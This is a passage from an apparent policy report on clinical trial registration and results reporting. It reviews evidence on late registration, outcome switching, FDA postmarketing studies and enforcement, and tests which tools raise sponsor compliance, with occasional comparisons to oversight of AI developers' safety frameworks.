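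The BMJ study is the clearest evidence on how late sponsors register trials and whether they face any consequences. The journal's editors flagged 287 trials submitted between 2019 and 2023, and the researchers confirmed that 239 had not been prospectively registered on an accepted registry. They followed up the 176 submitted by the end of 2021. Investigators had registered 146 of these late and seven on a registry that the journal editors' committee does not accept. They had not registered the other 23 anywhere. The median delay after the first participant joined was 193 days, and a quarter of the late registrations were delayed by at least 538 days. The 21 days that US law allows cannot explain much of this, since only a tenth of the delays were shorter than 19.4 days.

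Journals eventually published 155 of the 176 trials, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the prospective registration rule. Only 24 of the papers acknowledged the registration problem. From 2021 The BMJ also asked authors whether they had registered prospectively. Of the 72 who answered and had registered late, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question or assumed that ethics committee approval counted as registration.

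The researchers took enrollment dates from the manuscripts because earlier work had found some investigators changing the start date on the registry to make a late registration look early. They did not measure how often investigators do this. Their results, and the explanations that Al-Durra and colleagues collected, are at least as consistent with carelessness as with manipulation.

It is also unclear how much late registration distorts trial results. Registered trials in the Cochrane sample had a lower risk of bias than unregistered ones, but they were also larger and more recent. Well-organized teams may both register their trials and run them properly.

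### Changing the main outcome

Outcome switching matters because a trial that measures enough outcomes will probably show a benefit on one of them by luck. Suppose a drug has no effect and a trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes. Under the usual test for statistical significance, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of significantly favoring the drug, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^14, or about 30%. Real outcomes are related, which lowers the figure, but a sponsor free to choose its main outcome after seeing the results can still report a success far more often than the intended 2.5% of the time.

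*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from leading journals. Only 147 were adequately registered, meaning that the researchers had registered before the trial ended and had clearly described the main outcome. In 46 of the 147 (31%), the published main outcome differed from the registered one. The team could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these 46 trials, and in 19 of them it favored a statistically significant result.

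*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2015 review of 27 such studies found the same median rate, 31%. Half of the studies found rates between 17% and 45%. Eight also examined the effect on the results, and switching favored significant findings in about half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes the investigators had measured.

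The COMPare team went further by trying to get the errors corrected. They checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. For each trial, they listed the outcomes specified before it began, then searched the paper for them. They counted declared changes as correct, because the CONSORT guideline lets investigators change outcomes if they say so and give reasons. When they found undeclared discrepancies, they wrote to the journal.

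They sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%). That percentage includes discrepancies in secondary outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the 31%. The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 main outcomes the investigators had specified (76%), and the papers for 13 trials omitted at least one. The papers also left out 45% of the secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial.

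| Journal | Trials checked | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers, but the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply. It added that readers could compare the paper with the registration and protocol themselves, a task that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were mainly a problem for registry operators. Both journals said they lacked the space to report every outcome that investigators had specified, which is hard to reconcile with the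 number of new outcomes in the papers they printed.

The editors of *Annals* raised the most substantial objection, arguing that early plans are sometimes wrong, that registry entries can be vague or out of date, and that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". Investigators do sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, and COMPare allowed for this by accepting any declared change. However, authors had declared only 14% of the outcomes they added. The objection about registries is stronger. For one *Annals* trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, two on separate registries and one in the protocol.

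COMPare covered six weeks of trial reports in five prestigious journals, and the low rate for *The BMJ* is based on four main outcomes. The team did not judge why discrepancies arose or whether they changed a trial's conclusion. Their coding seems reliable, because they posted every assessment online, where the investigators and editors could dispute it, and learned of only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

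### One trial from registration to publication

To look for an outcome switch, a reader opens the last version in the registry's archive saved before the first participant joined and lists its outcomes, including how and when the investigators planned to measure each one. The reader then checks the published paper for each outcome and for any statement that the investigators changed the plan.

If a sponsor changes its outcome only in the paper, the paper won't match the current registry entry. If the sponsor also edits the entry to match the paper, only the older version of the entry shows the change. The method works less well when a trial appears on more than one registry, as 18% of the registered trials in the specialty journal sample did, because the entries may differ.

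One of the COMPare trials tested the hepatitis C drug combination sofosbuvir-velpatasvir, which 624 patients took for 12 weeks. Its registry entry listed two main outcomes, whether the virus was still undetectable 12 weeks after treatment ended (the usual definition of a cure) and how many patients stopped treatment because of side effects. The *New England Journal* published the trial in late 2015. The table compares several registered outcomes with what the paper reported.

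| Registered outcome | What the paper contained | COMPare's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main: patients who stopped treatment because of side effects | 1 of 624, presented as a secondary outcome | Reported, but incorrectly |
| Secondary: virus undetectable four weeks after treatment ended | Results for the fourth week of treatment | Missing |
| Secondary: virus undetectable during treatment, up to week 8 | Results for weeks 2 and 4 | Not reported at the registered time |
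| Secondary: change in the amount of virus since the start | The average at the start, with no later average to compare | Missing |
| Secondary: patients in whom treatment failed | None during treatment, one afterward | Correct |

The COMPare team wrote to the journal, which rejected the letter but gave journalists a list of what it considered the team's mistakes. The editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended when they discussed the second outcome in the table. They suggested that readers could infer the change in the amount of virus from other figures in the paper, but the paper did not contain enough data to calculate it. They also defended the paper's reporting of treatment failures, which COMPare had already marked as correct.

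None of this casts doubt on the drug. One patient in 624 stopping because of side effects is an excellent result, and the company had no obvious reason to play it down. So a mismatch with the registry is weak evidence of concealment by itself. But the dated entry let the two sides argue over specific outcomes and weeks, and let outsiders see that the editors had misread one of them. Omissions like this are harder in summary results posted on the registry than in a journal article, because the Final Rule requires data for every registered main and secondary outcome.

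### Enrollment targets and shortfalls

Carlisle and colleagues (2015), in *Unsuccessful trial accrual and human subjects protections*, examined 2,579 trials that closed in 2011. Of these, 481 (19%) either stopped because of poor recruitment or finished with less than 85% of the participants the sponsor expected. About 48,000 people had joined those 481 trials. Trials without industry funding fell short more often (25%) than industry trials (16%).

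A trial that enrolls too few people may be unable to answer its question. Suppose a sponsor calculates that 400 participants will give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size. If it recruits 200, the chance falls to about 51%, and if it recruits 90, to about 26%. The participants take the same risks as in a full trial, for a result that is probably inconclusive.

Counts of trials that stopped early are a rougher guide. In the California sample, investigators terminated 154 of 1,091 trials (14%), but a trial can end early because the treatment is clearly working or doing harm, as well as because recruitment failed. Malički and colleagues did not separate the reasons for stopping. They also left out trials that closed without enrolling anyone, which are the most complete recruitment failures.

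Enrollment shortfalls are easy to overlook on the registry. The law requires sponsors to replace the target with the actual number, so the current entry for a finished trial doesn't show how many people the sponsor had hoped to recruit. Sponsors can also lower the estimate while the trial is still recruiting. If a sponsor plans for 400 people, cuts its estimate to 100 and recruits 90, it has reached 90% of its latest target but less than a quarter of its original one. Researchers measuring shortfalls therefore have to state which version of the entry they take targets from, preferably the last one before enrollment began.

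Missing an enrollment target is usually a failed forecast. Recruitment depends on how many eligible patients exist, whether they agree to take part, and whether a competing trial opens nearby, so a sponsor can work hard at it and still fail. Once investigators have the data, reporting the registered outcome is almost entirely up to them, so an undeclared switch of outcomes is a better sign of a broken promise than low enrollment. That changes when a regulator has ordered the company to do the study.

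### Studies the FDA required or companies promised

In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its own experts, who noted how little safety data the manufacturer had provided. The agency ordered the company to run a study of 300 patients to investigate side effects including liver damage. By the fall of 2025 the company had enrolled 21 patients, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug's approval.

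The missing patients greatly limited what the study could show. If none of 300 patients developed a particular side effect, doctors could be 95% confident that it affected fewer than 1% of patients. If none of 21 did, they could be equally confident only that it affected fewer than about 13%.

A postmarketing requirement is a study that the FDA can legally demand from a company. Most concern a serious safety risk, the use of a drug in children, or whether a drug with accelerated approval works. A postmarketing commitment is a study that the company agrees to run without being legally obliged to. Both kinds have deadlines. The FDA counts a study as fulfilled when it accepts the final report, and can release a company from a study that is no longer feasible or useful.

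Estimates of how often companies finish these studies vary widely. The highest comes from a paper in *JAMA Network Open*, summarized in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. RAPS wrote that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs, but the underlying count was of trials. Companies completed 76 of 88 trials (86%) across 59 drugs and made most of the results public on ClinicalTrials.gov or elsewhere.

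The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen examined 88 drugs that had been on the market for at least five years by the end of 1999. Its report, *The Drug Industry’s Performance in Finishing Postmarketing Research (Phase IV) Studies*, found that companies had completed all the promised studies for only 11. One FDA reviewer told the group that the agency had "no way to enforce" those promises. Congress gave the agency stronger powers in 2007, and a 2017 paper in the *New England Journal* examined studies that the FDA had required since then. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% and had not started 20%, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*.

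| Count | What the researchers counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 88 drugs, at least five years after approval | All promised studies complete for 13% of drugs by December 1999 |
| *New England Journal* paper, in Mezher | Required studies, after five to six years | 54% completed, 20% not started |
| Deshmukh and colleagues, in RAPS | 177 follow-up trials for accelerated approvals, 2012 to 2021 | 54% missed their due date |
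| Craven (2024), in *Study finds a majority of new drug approvals subject to PREA requirements* | Drugs approved from 2015 to 2021 that needed trials in children | Studies still ongoing for more than half, after a median of 5.6 years |
| Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* | 316 requirements that the FDA set in fiscal 2018 | 35% completed and 24% delayed by September 2024 |
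| *JAMA Network Open* paper, in RAPS | 88 trials for 59 drugs | 86% completed |

These findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The 86% is the share of trials that companies had completed, including any that finished years late. Deshmukh and colleagues found that more than half of the trials they studied were late. A company can also finish a trial well before the FDA accepts the report, so a count of finished trials will be higher than the agency's figures. The FDA's totals also include laboratory toxicology and other work besides clinical trials. Counting by drug lowers the rate further, because one unfinished study makes a drug count as incomplete. This is part of the reason Public Citizen's figure is so low.

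The age of the obligations matters too. After about six years, companies had completed 35% of the requirements and 69% of the commitments from fiscal 2018, though many of the unfinished requirements were not yet due. The FDA often orders pediatric trials and long-term safety studies as requirements, and both take years, while some commitments may be much simpler. The difference in completion rates therefore doesn't show that companies take voluntary promises more seriously than legal duties.

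The FDA prefers to report how many studies are on schedule, which in fiscal 2024 was 70% of the 1,636 open requirements and 80% of the 386 open commitments. It responded to the 2017 *New England Journal* paper by saying that 88% of studies were on schedule. A study that has not started can be on schedule if its first deadline has not passed, so the agency and its critics could both be right. The researchers replied that some of the schedules were too long, according to The Rheumatologist, a trade magazine.

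The same article describes a dispute over Victoza, a diabetes drug that had shown signs of causing thyroid cancer in animals. The FDA had ordered its maker, Novo Nordisk, to set up a 15-year registry of thyroid cancer cases, with a protocol due in July 2010. The agency's website listed the project as delayed, and the researchers contended that the company had never submitted a protocol. Novo Nordisk pointed to the project's ClinicalTrials.gov record, which showed that enrollment had begun in January 2012, and said it had interviewed 996 patients. The project was late but under way, and the FDA's "delayed" label could also have applied to a project that had never begun.

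Given enough time, companies finish most of the studies they owe the FDA, and the FDA releases them from most of the rest. When Congress strengthened the rules in September 2007, companies had 1,636 unfinished studies. By the end of 2024, they had fulfilled or been released from 98% of them, according to the FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. Of the 1,553 studies that the agency's drug center oversees, companies had fulfilled 1,119 (72%), and the FDA had released them from 406 (26%). The other 28 were still open after more than 17 years, half of them officially delayed.

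Most of those releases may well have been sensible, since a study can become pointless once other evidence answers its question. But the review gives only the number of releases, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given release was reasonable or the company just waited until the FDA gave up.

The FDA also depends on companies to report their progress each year. Of the 750 annual reports due in fiscal 2024, the agency received 583 (78%) on time and had not received 101 (13%) by the end of the year. Its public database removes a study one year after the FDA marks it as fulfilled or released. For *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (2025), researchers had to reconstruct the missing entries from archived copies of the database, and they filed a Freedom of Information request for the due dates of 24 studies that the archives did not contain.

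## What raised compliance: experiments and changes of policy

Sponsors report a larger share of their trials than they did in 2011. Over the same years, HHS tightened the rules, campaigners published rankings and universities hired staff, so the rising rate alone cannot show which of these changes mattered. Two randomized experiments come closest to isolating a cause, and both tested the effect of an email, the mildest tool available.

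### Reminders

Maruani and colleagues (*The BMJ*, 2014) ran a randomized trial whose subjects were themselves clinical trials. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov for phase 4 trials, which test products already on the market, and kept those that had a US site, had stopped recruiting and had no posted results. The trials had finished between October 2008 and January 2011, so their results were overdue as far as the public record showed. Restricting the study to phase 4 avoided most disputes about exemptions, because the one-year deadline applied only to approved products at the time. It also left many trials with missing results to study, since Prayle and colleagues had found results for only 31.3% of the phase 4 trials in their sample.

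ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Posting of Basic Results of Clinical Trials*, a copy of the experiment's own registry record, gives the number of trials as 379. The team emailed the responsible parties for a randomly chosen group of the trials and sent the others nothing. They left out trials if they could not find a public email address, and people who are hard to find may also be less likely to act on a reminder.

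The email, which looked like a survey, told recipients that their trial's primary completion date had passed more than a year earlier and asked why they had not posted the results. *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2014) describes the survey as a "cover" for reminding people of the 2007 law, although the researchers also planned to analyze the answers.

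| Time after the email | Emailed group with results posted | Control group with results posted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 19% | 13% | 6 points |
| Six months | 24% | 14% | 10 points |

The emails probably worked, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The central estimate is one extra set of results for every ten emails. With about 190 trials in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the six-month difference runs from roughly 2 to 18 percentage points, and chance could explain the difference at three months.

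Three-quarters of the emailed trials still had no results after six months, although the law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. The emails came from the public hospital system of Paris, which could not fine anyone. Recipients may also have responded because the question showed that somebody was checking, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of being reminded.

Sponsors in the control group posted results for 14% of their trials within six months, although nobody had emailed them. If the researchers had emailed everyone and counted who then complied, they would have credited the email with a gain of 24 points instead of 10. An agency that judges its warning letters by how many recipients later comply overstates their effect in the same way, and the error grows if it follows recipients for longer.

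The other experiment tested whether emails could increase registration. The German registry DRKS had several hundred entries that researchers had started but never finished, which were hidden from the public. For a master's dissertation, Lisa Bieselt randomly divided 756 of them into three groups. Researchers in one group got an email about the possible consequences of not registering, those in another got an email of encouragement, and those in the third got no email. Five weeks later, researchers had completed 11% of the entries in the emailed groups and 4% of those in the third, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, a later study at a German university medical center that cites both experiments.

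TranspariMED's *New study suggests that simple nudges could improve clinical trial registration* adds that the two wordings produced similar numbers of completed registrations (p = 0.317), but one did much better at getting researchers to delete entries for studies that never began. TranspariMED says this was the encouraging email, but its labels for the two emails are inconsistent, so the warning may have been the better one. DRKS had already been sending automatic reminders after two, four and eight weeks and then every six months, so the new emails got responses from some people who had ignored earlier ones. The new emails worked best on entries less than 200 days old. The follow-up lasted only five weeks, and Bieselt did not test whether emails would get researchers to report results.

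Both experiments tested messages to people who were already late, so neither shows what a warning before the deadline would do. *Recommendations of the Working Group* (2025), written for the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, recommends starting earlier, with a warning as soon as a trial ends and a reminder from twelve months afterward. It also recommends that the French medicines agency remind sponsors of their duty to post results during inspections.

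Reminders cost very little. Most of the work is finding the right person to remind, which is harder for outsiders because in 2014 the registry removed contact addresses from the public records of finished trials. Reminders also need a due date, so they would suit an AI developer's duty under California's SB 53 to publish changes to its framework within 30 days, but not a promise that applies only when the developer itself decides that a condition has been met.

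### The journal editors' rule

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) threatened not to publish unregistered trials and gave ongoing trials until September 13, 2005, to register. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted the registry's entries about four months before the deadline and four weeks after it.

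| Registry entries | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 | Up 73% |
| Trials registered by federal agencies, mainly NIH | 8,688 | 9,796 | Up 13% |
| Trials registered by companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | Up 129% |
| Trials registered by universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | Nearly 18 times as many |

Registrations spiked in the weeks immediately before and after September 13, a date with no significance in US law. Many of the new registrations were not required by law. The 1997 Act covered only trials conducted under an investigational new drug application, the filing that lets a company test an unapproved drug or use. Trials outside such filings made up 4% of companies' registered trials in May and 45% of those they added over the summer. Universities and foundations ran 52% of their newly registered trials outside the United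 States.

Zarin and colleagues, who worked for the library that runs the registry, had no comparison group, and drug companies were under other pressures at the time. Safety scandals over the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller Vioxx had embarrassed them, and in January 2005 the industry's trade associations had promised to register most trials. Those pressures could explain a steady rise in registrations by companies, but not a spike around the editors' deadline or the registration of trials that summer by hundreds of universities and foundations, many of them foreign.

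Part of the jump came from sponsors clearing a one-time backlog, but registration settled at a much higher level than before. The registry gained about 48 studies a week on average from its opening in 2000 until May 2005. When Laine, De Angelis and colleagues reviewed the editors' rule in June 2007, the registry held more than 40,000 trials and was gaining over 200 a week. The editors were judging their own policy, but the count came from the registry's director.

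Japan's experience was less encouraging. Tang, Fukuzawa and colleagues (2013), in *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, traced 2,779 Japanese academic trials on the country's largest registry, which opened in June 2005. Researchers registered 112 trials in September 2005, then fewer than 40 a month until the middle of 2008. Registrations began to rise that June, around the time the editors widened their rule to include early-phase trials. They grew quickly after April 2009, when the government issued ethical guidelines, without legal force, that called for every trial in Japan to be registered, and reached 129 a month a year later. Several other changes happened in the same two years, so Tang and colleagues could only suggest what caused the growth, but the editors' first rule evidently did not create a lasting habit of registration among Japanese academics.

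The editors' threat also improved some of what sponsors wrote. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries used a vague label such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. The registry's staff could require companies to fill in the field, but the law set no standard for how informative the entry had to be. That month the ICMJE announced that its editors would count an entry as inadequate if a field was blank or uninformative. By October Merck had corrected 119 of the 120, though it also had its own reasons to appear open because it made Vioxx.

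Companies were less thorough about main outcomes, leaving that field blank in 24% of the trials they registered that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, Merck for 9 of 46 and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registering a trial is not by itself a good sign that the sponsor is following the policy. Similarly, an AI company can publish its safety framework on time and still leave it vague.

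Compliance seems to have been higher in journals that applied the rule more strictly. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined 302 randomized trials that core clinical journals published in November 2010. It found that 38 of the 39 papers in the ICMJE's member journals gave a registration number, compared with 95 of the 190 in other journals that said they followed the committee's requirements. Trial teams had registered 64% of the trials in these two groups of journals combined and 52% of the 73 trials in journals that made no such claim, a difference that could be due to chance. The member journals also attract the best-organized trials, so the rule does not account for all of their near-perfect record. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study which found that 28% of trials in ten leading general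 and specialty journals were still unregistered.

The rule did not increase the reporting of results, which the editors had not asked for. By June 2010, researchers had listed 90% of the Japanese trials as unpublished. The 2007 review may have discouraged posting results. It said that editors would not count a results summary of under 500 words as prior publication, but warned that they might count anything more detailed. Researchers who wanted to publish in journals therefore had a reason to keep full results off the registry.

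To enforce registration, editors had to read a public record and be willing to reject a good paper. The BMJ study in the previous section found that many journals weren't willing to, which is probably why late registration stayed common after failure to register became rare in the top journals.

### The 2007 law and the 2017 rule

Kirillova (2012), in *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, grouped every finished trial on the registry by the year it ended and checked which had posted results by January 1, 2012. Among trials marked in the registry as covered by the reporting section of the 2007 law, sponsors had posted results for 11% of those that ended in 2006, 19% for 2007, 36% for 2008 and 28% for 2009.

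The rise fits the timing of the law, which took effect in September 2007 and covered trials then in progress. However, the early figures are a poor baseline, because most sponsors whose trials ended in 2006 did not have to report results, and the registry had no place to post them until September 2008. Sponsors of the 2009 trials also had a year less to report late than sponsors of the 2008 trials.

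A comparison within a single year avoids some of these problems. In their 2009 cohort, Prayle and colleagues found a 12-point gap in reporting between trials with and without a one-year deadline, and they attributed it to the law. But the trials with the deadline tested approved drugs and were probably more often late-stage trials, which sponsors report more often anyway, so the law's effect may be smaller than 12 points. Even a 12-point effect would be only about as large as the one the Paris emails produced.

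Audits from before and after the Final Rule of 2017 cannot be compared well because they counted different kinds of trials. Under the rule, on-time reporting did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019.

The rule did help outsiders check compliance, because its clearer definition of a covered trial let a computer program list overdue trials by name. HHS took more than nine years to write that definition into regulation. A legislature that wants outsiders to check AI developers could save time by defining in the statute what developers must report.

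### Pressure on British universities

British universities register trials in both Europe and the United States, but politicians pressed them mainly about the European register, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the pressure achieved.

Universities initially reported few of their trial results. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found that commercial sponsors had reported 68.1% of their due trials on the EU register and non-commercial sponsors 11.0%, according to Physician's Weekly. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up the issue in 2019 and 2020, and called universities' lack of transparency "deeply disappointing". In 2019 the European Commission and European medicines regulators wrote jointly to sponsors to remind them of their duty to post results.

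Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2021) state in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* that British universities had made "very strong progress" on the EU register since late 2018, but they give no rate for before or after. The missing rates matter because co-author Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, had campaigned for the improvement.

Their own count covers the American registry. In October 2020, the thirty universities with the largest grants from Britain's Medical Research Council had 1,634 trials there that had been completed more than 395 days earlier. The universities had posted results on time for 26 (1.6%), late for 140 (8.6%), and not at all for 1,468 (89.8%). Imperial College London had recently posted the results of a trial that ended more than sixteen years earlier, so a trial's age did not necessarily prevent reporting.

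Keestra and colleagues conclude that universities did not extend their European effort to the American registry because nobody was pressing them to. The figures fit that reading, but two other explanations are possible. First, European rules required results for trials on the EU register, whereas the program Keestra and colleagues used to check for breaches of US law found only four at these universities. It may have missed some because it did not reflect a February 2020 court ruling that extended the law to older trials, but most of the 1,468 trials would still have been lawful. Second, some trials may have been on both registers, with results only on the European one, though the researchers could not tell how many.

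The comparison also cannot show which pressure raised compliance, because the committee's questions, the regulators' letters and a public tracker all reached the same universities within about two years. Each required few resources from its sponsor, although a parliamentary committee can pursue only a few subjects at a time. Even if the improvement was as large as Keestra and colleagues say, it was narrow, because universities fixed the list that politicians were reading and did not fix a longer one.

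### Public rankings

*The TrialsTracker* (Powell-Smith, Goldacre and colleagues, 2016) presented the first automated ranking of sponsors. Its program downloaded the whole registry, selected trials that had finished at least two years earlier, and searched for their results on the registry and in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. It ranked every sponsor with more than 30 trials. In October 2016, the program found no results for 11,714 of 25,927 trials (45.2%).

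By default, the site ranked sponsors by the number of trials with missing results rather than the percentage, which put well-known names at the top. Sanofi came first, with results missing for 285 of its 435 trials. The Paris hospital system that had emailed other sponsors about their overdue results was fourth, with 186 of 292.

Automation made the ranking easier to repeat but less accurate on individual trials. Powell-Smith and colleagues compared it with an earlier manual audit of American academic centers. The overall reporting rates were close, at 60% by the program's count and 66% by the manual one, but the two methods disagreed on 879 of the 2,562 trials they both covered, about a third. Some sponsors were therefore being blamed for withholding results they had published. Powell-Smith and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a trial is not properly reported if its paper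 omits the registration number.

The Oxford team's later site, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, avoids most of this trouble by checking only the legal duty to post on the registry. On the home page, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the Bennett Institute writes, "The FDA are not publicly tracking compliance. So we are, here." The site lists overdue trials, the fines the government could have imposed and the fines it has collected. The team was still updating the data in November 2026.

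No controlled study shows that either tracker changed what sponsors did. Powell-Smith and colleagues hoped that other researchers would measure the effect, and Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues wrote only that such information "may help" to raise reporting rates. The team published every sponsor's ranking at once, so they had no comparison group. They could have tested the effect by publishing the rankings for a random half of sponsors first.

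The best sign that naming institutions raises compliance comes from journalism. Keyes and colleagues report that the health news site STAT published the compliance figures of 40 named institutions, and that a 2020 follow-up found large gains at the same places. They also cite the Medical University of South Carolina, where compliance rose by 98% in the year after it hired a full-time registry administrator and built checks into its ethics review, and Johns Hopkins, which improved after hiring three people and adopting a formal policy. These accounts suggest that publicity might work by persuading universities to pay someone to do the job. But overdue results accumulate on the registry over time, the Final Rule took effect during the same period, and institutions whose improvement programs fail rarely write papers about them.

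There is some evidence against a strong effect from public tracking. The FDAAA tracker was already public in 2018, and its creators found that on-time reporting stayed flat from July of that year. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* attributes the gains in Europe to the EU tracker combined with an advocacy campaign, which led policymakers to demand change. A ranking may matter mostly because it shows people with power who has failed to report.

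Trackers run by outsiders cost the enforcer nothing, though the Bennett Institute asks visitors for donations. Powell-Smith and colleagues put the marginal cost of each new count close to zero. A program can do the counting because registry records use standard fields and dates. A person has to read and judge each AI framework, which costs far more per company.

### Funders

Funders can withhold grants, and in 2016 Vice President Joe Biden threatened that publicly funded researchers who hid results would lose support. This power had little visible effect in its first years, when very few NIH-funded trials reported on time.

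In August 2022 the HHS inspector general audited NIH and concluded that it "did not ensure" that all the trials it funded met federal reporting requirements. NIH then promised more communication and, "if needed, enforcement actions". The office that sets its grant policy has since sent grantees more than 300 letters about potential noncompliance, according to Keyes and colleagues. They do not name any grantee that lost money or report how many recipients later posted results. Bruckner accepts that NIH has begun to check the trials it funds, but complains that it does not seem to be tackling the backlog from earlier years.

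Without a control group, even a high response to NIH's letters would be hard to interpret, since some recipients would have reported anyway. A survey of academic organizations by Keyes and colleagues offers an indirect comparison. Of the organizations with a cancer center designated by NIH's National Cancer Institute, 81% had a policy on reporting results, against 59% of the rest. The median cancer center had 0.8 of a full-time post for registration and reporting, compared with 0.12 at other organizations. Institutions with the most federal money at stake seem to try harder, but they also run more trials and so need more staff.

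From April 2007, Japan required researchers to register a trial before applying for a health ministry research grant. Tang and colleagues saw no obvious effect on monthly registrations. The requirement applied to only one grant program, so it may have increased registration among applicants without noticeably changing the national total.

NIH may send warning letters instead of withholding grants because withholding a grant stops research that it chose to support, and may also harm scientists and patients who had nothing to do with the missing results. Journal editors had a similar reason not to reject good papers, but they set a public deadline and researchers believed they would enforce it.

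### The tools compared

| Tool | Effect | Strength of evidence | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email about overdue results | Results posted for 24% of trials after six months, against 14% without an email | Strong on cause, since researchers assigned the emails at random. The size is uncertain. | Very low |
| Email about unfinished registrations (Germany) | 11% completed after five weeks, against 4% | Strong on cause, but one small registry and a short follow-up | Very low |
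| Journal editors' refusal to publish unregistered trials | Registry entries up 73% in under five months, and a weekly rate about four times the earlier average by 2007 | Fairly strong, because the spike matched the deadline. No control group, and little lasting effect in Japan at first. | Low, if editors will reject good papers |
| 2007 law requiring results | 22% reported with a deadline, against 10% without | Weak to moderate. The two groups of trials differed. | High, counting the years of rule-making |
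| 2017 Final Rule | On-time rate flat from July 2018 to September 2019 | Weak. Audits before and after it counted different trials. | High |
| Parliamentary and regulatory pressure (UK and EU) | "Very strong progress" on the EU register, with no rates given, while 89.8% of due trials had no results on the US registry | Weak to moderate. Several pressures coincided, and legal duties differed. | Low, but needs political attention |
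| Public rankings and press reports | Large gains at 40 institutions that STAT named | Weak. No control group, and other rules changed at the same time. | None, when outsiders pay |
| Funders' letters and grant conditions | More than 300 NIH letters with no reported response rate. No obvious effect from Japan's grant condition. | Very weak | Low for letters, high for withheld grants |
| FDA Pre-Notices and Notices of Noncompliance | No fines as of October 2025 | Weak, for want of a control group | Moderate, since staff must review each case |

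## Letters, notices and fines: the FDA's enforcement record

The FDA can fine sponsors for overdue results, unlike the Paris hospital system that emailed sponsors about them. By mid-2026, almost 19 years after Congress gave it that power, the agency had not imposed any fines. Even so, most sponsors that get a formal letter from the FDA report their results.

### From a letter to a fine

Formal enforcement begins with a Pre-Notice, a letter telling a responsible party that it may have broken the registry law. The FDA asks the recipient to check its records, submit anything missing "promptly" and reply in writing. Thirty days after the letter arrives, FDA staff review the trial again. If they find a violation, the agency must issue a Notice of Noncompliance, its formal, published finding, and the recipient gets another 30 days to correct the problem. After that, the FDA can file an administrative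 complaint seeking a fine. It can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution.

The FDA doesn't have to issue a Notice until it has determined that a violation exists, so it can keep the number of Notices low by leaving reviews unfinished.

| Step | What the recipient faces | How often the FDA has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder message | A request to comply, with no formal finding | More than 2,200 recipients on March 30, 2026 |
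| Pre-Notice | A review after 30 days, and publication of the letter since December 2023 | 232 from 2013 to April 2026, by Wicks and Clissold's count |
| Notice of Noncompliance | A published finding, and 30 days to correct the violation | Eight by July 2026 and two more that October |
| Fine | Up to $15,107, plus up to $15,107 a day if the violation continues | None by July 2026 |

The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists the first eight Notices and shows no penalty for any of them. In *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, Russo (2026) reported that the October letters went to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma.

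The FDA sent 14 Pre-Notices in 2013 and 2014, one in the next five years, and 31 in 2020, according to the dates in its *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*. It sent 26 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 39 in 2023, and has averaged about 40 a year since. By comparison, the TrialsTracker figures for April 2025 imply that about 5,650 trials had overdue results.

Escalation is slow. The table gives the dates for the eight Notices on the FDA's list.

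| Responsible party | Pre-Notice | Notice | Months between | Closing letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 | December 2021 |
| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 | May 2022 |
| An academic investigator | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 | December 2021 |
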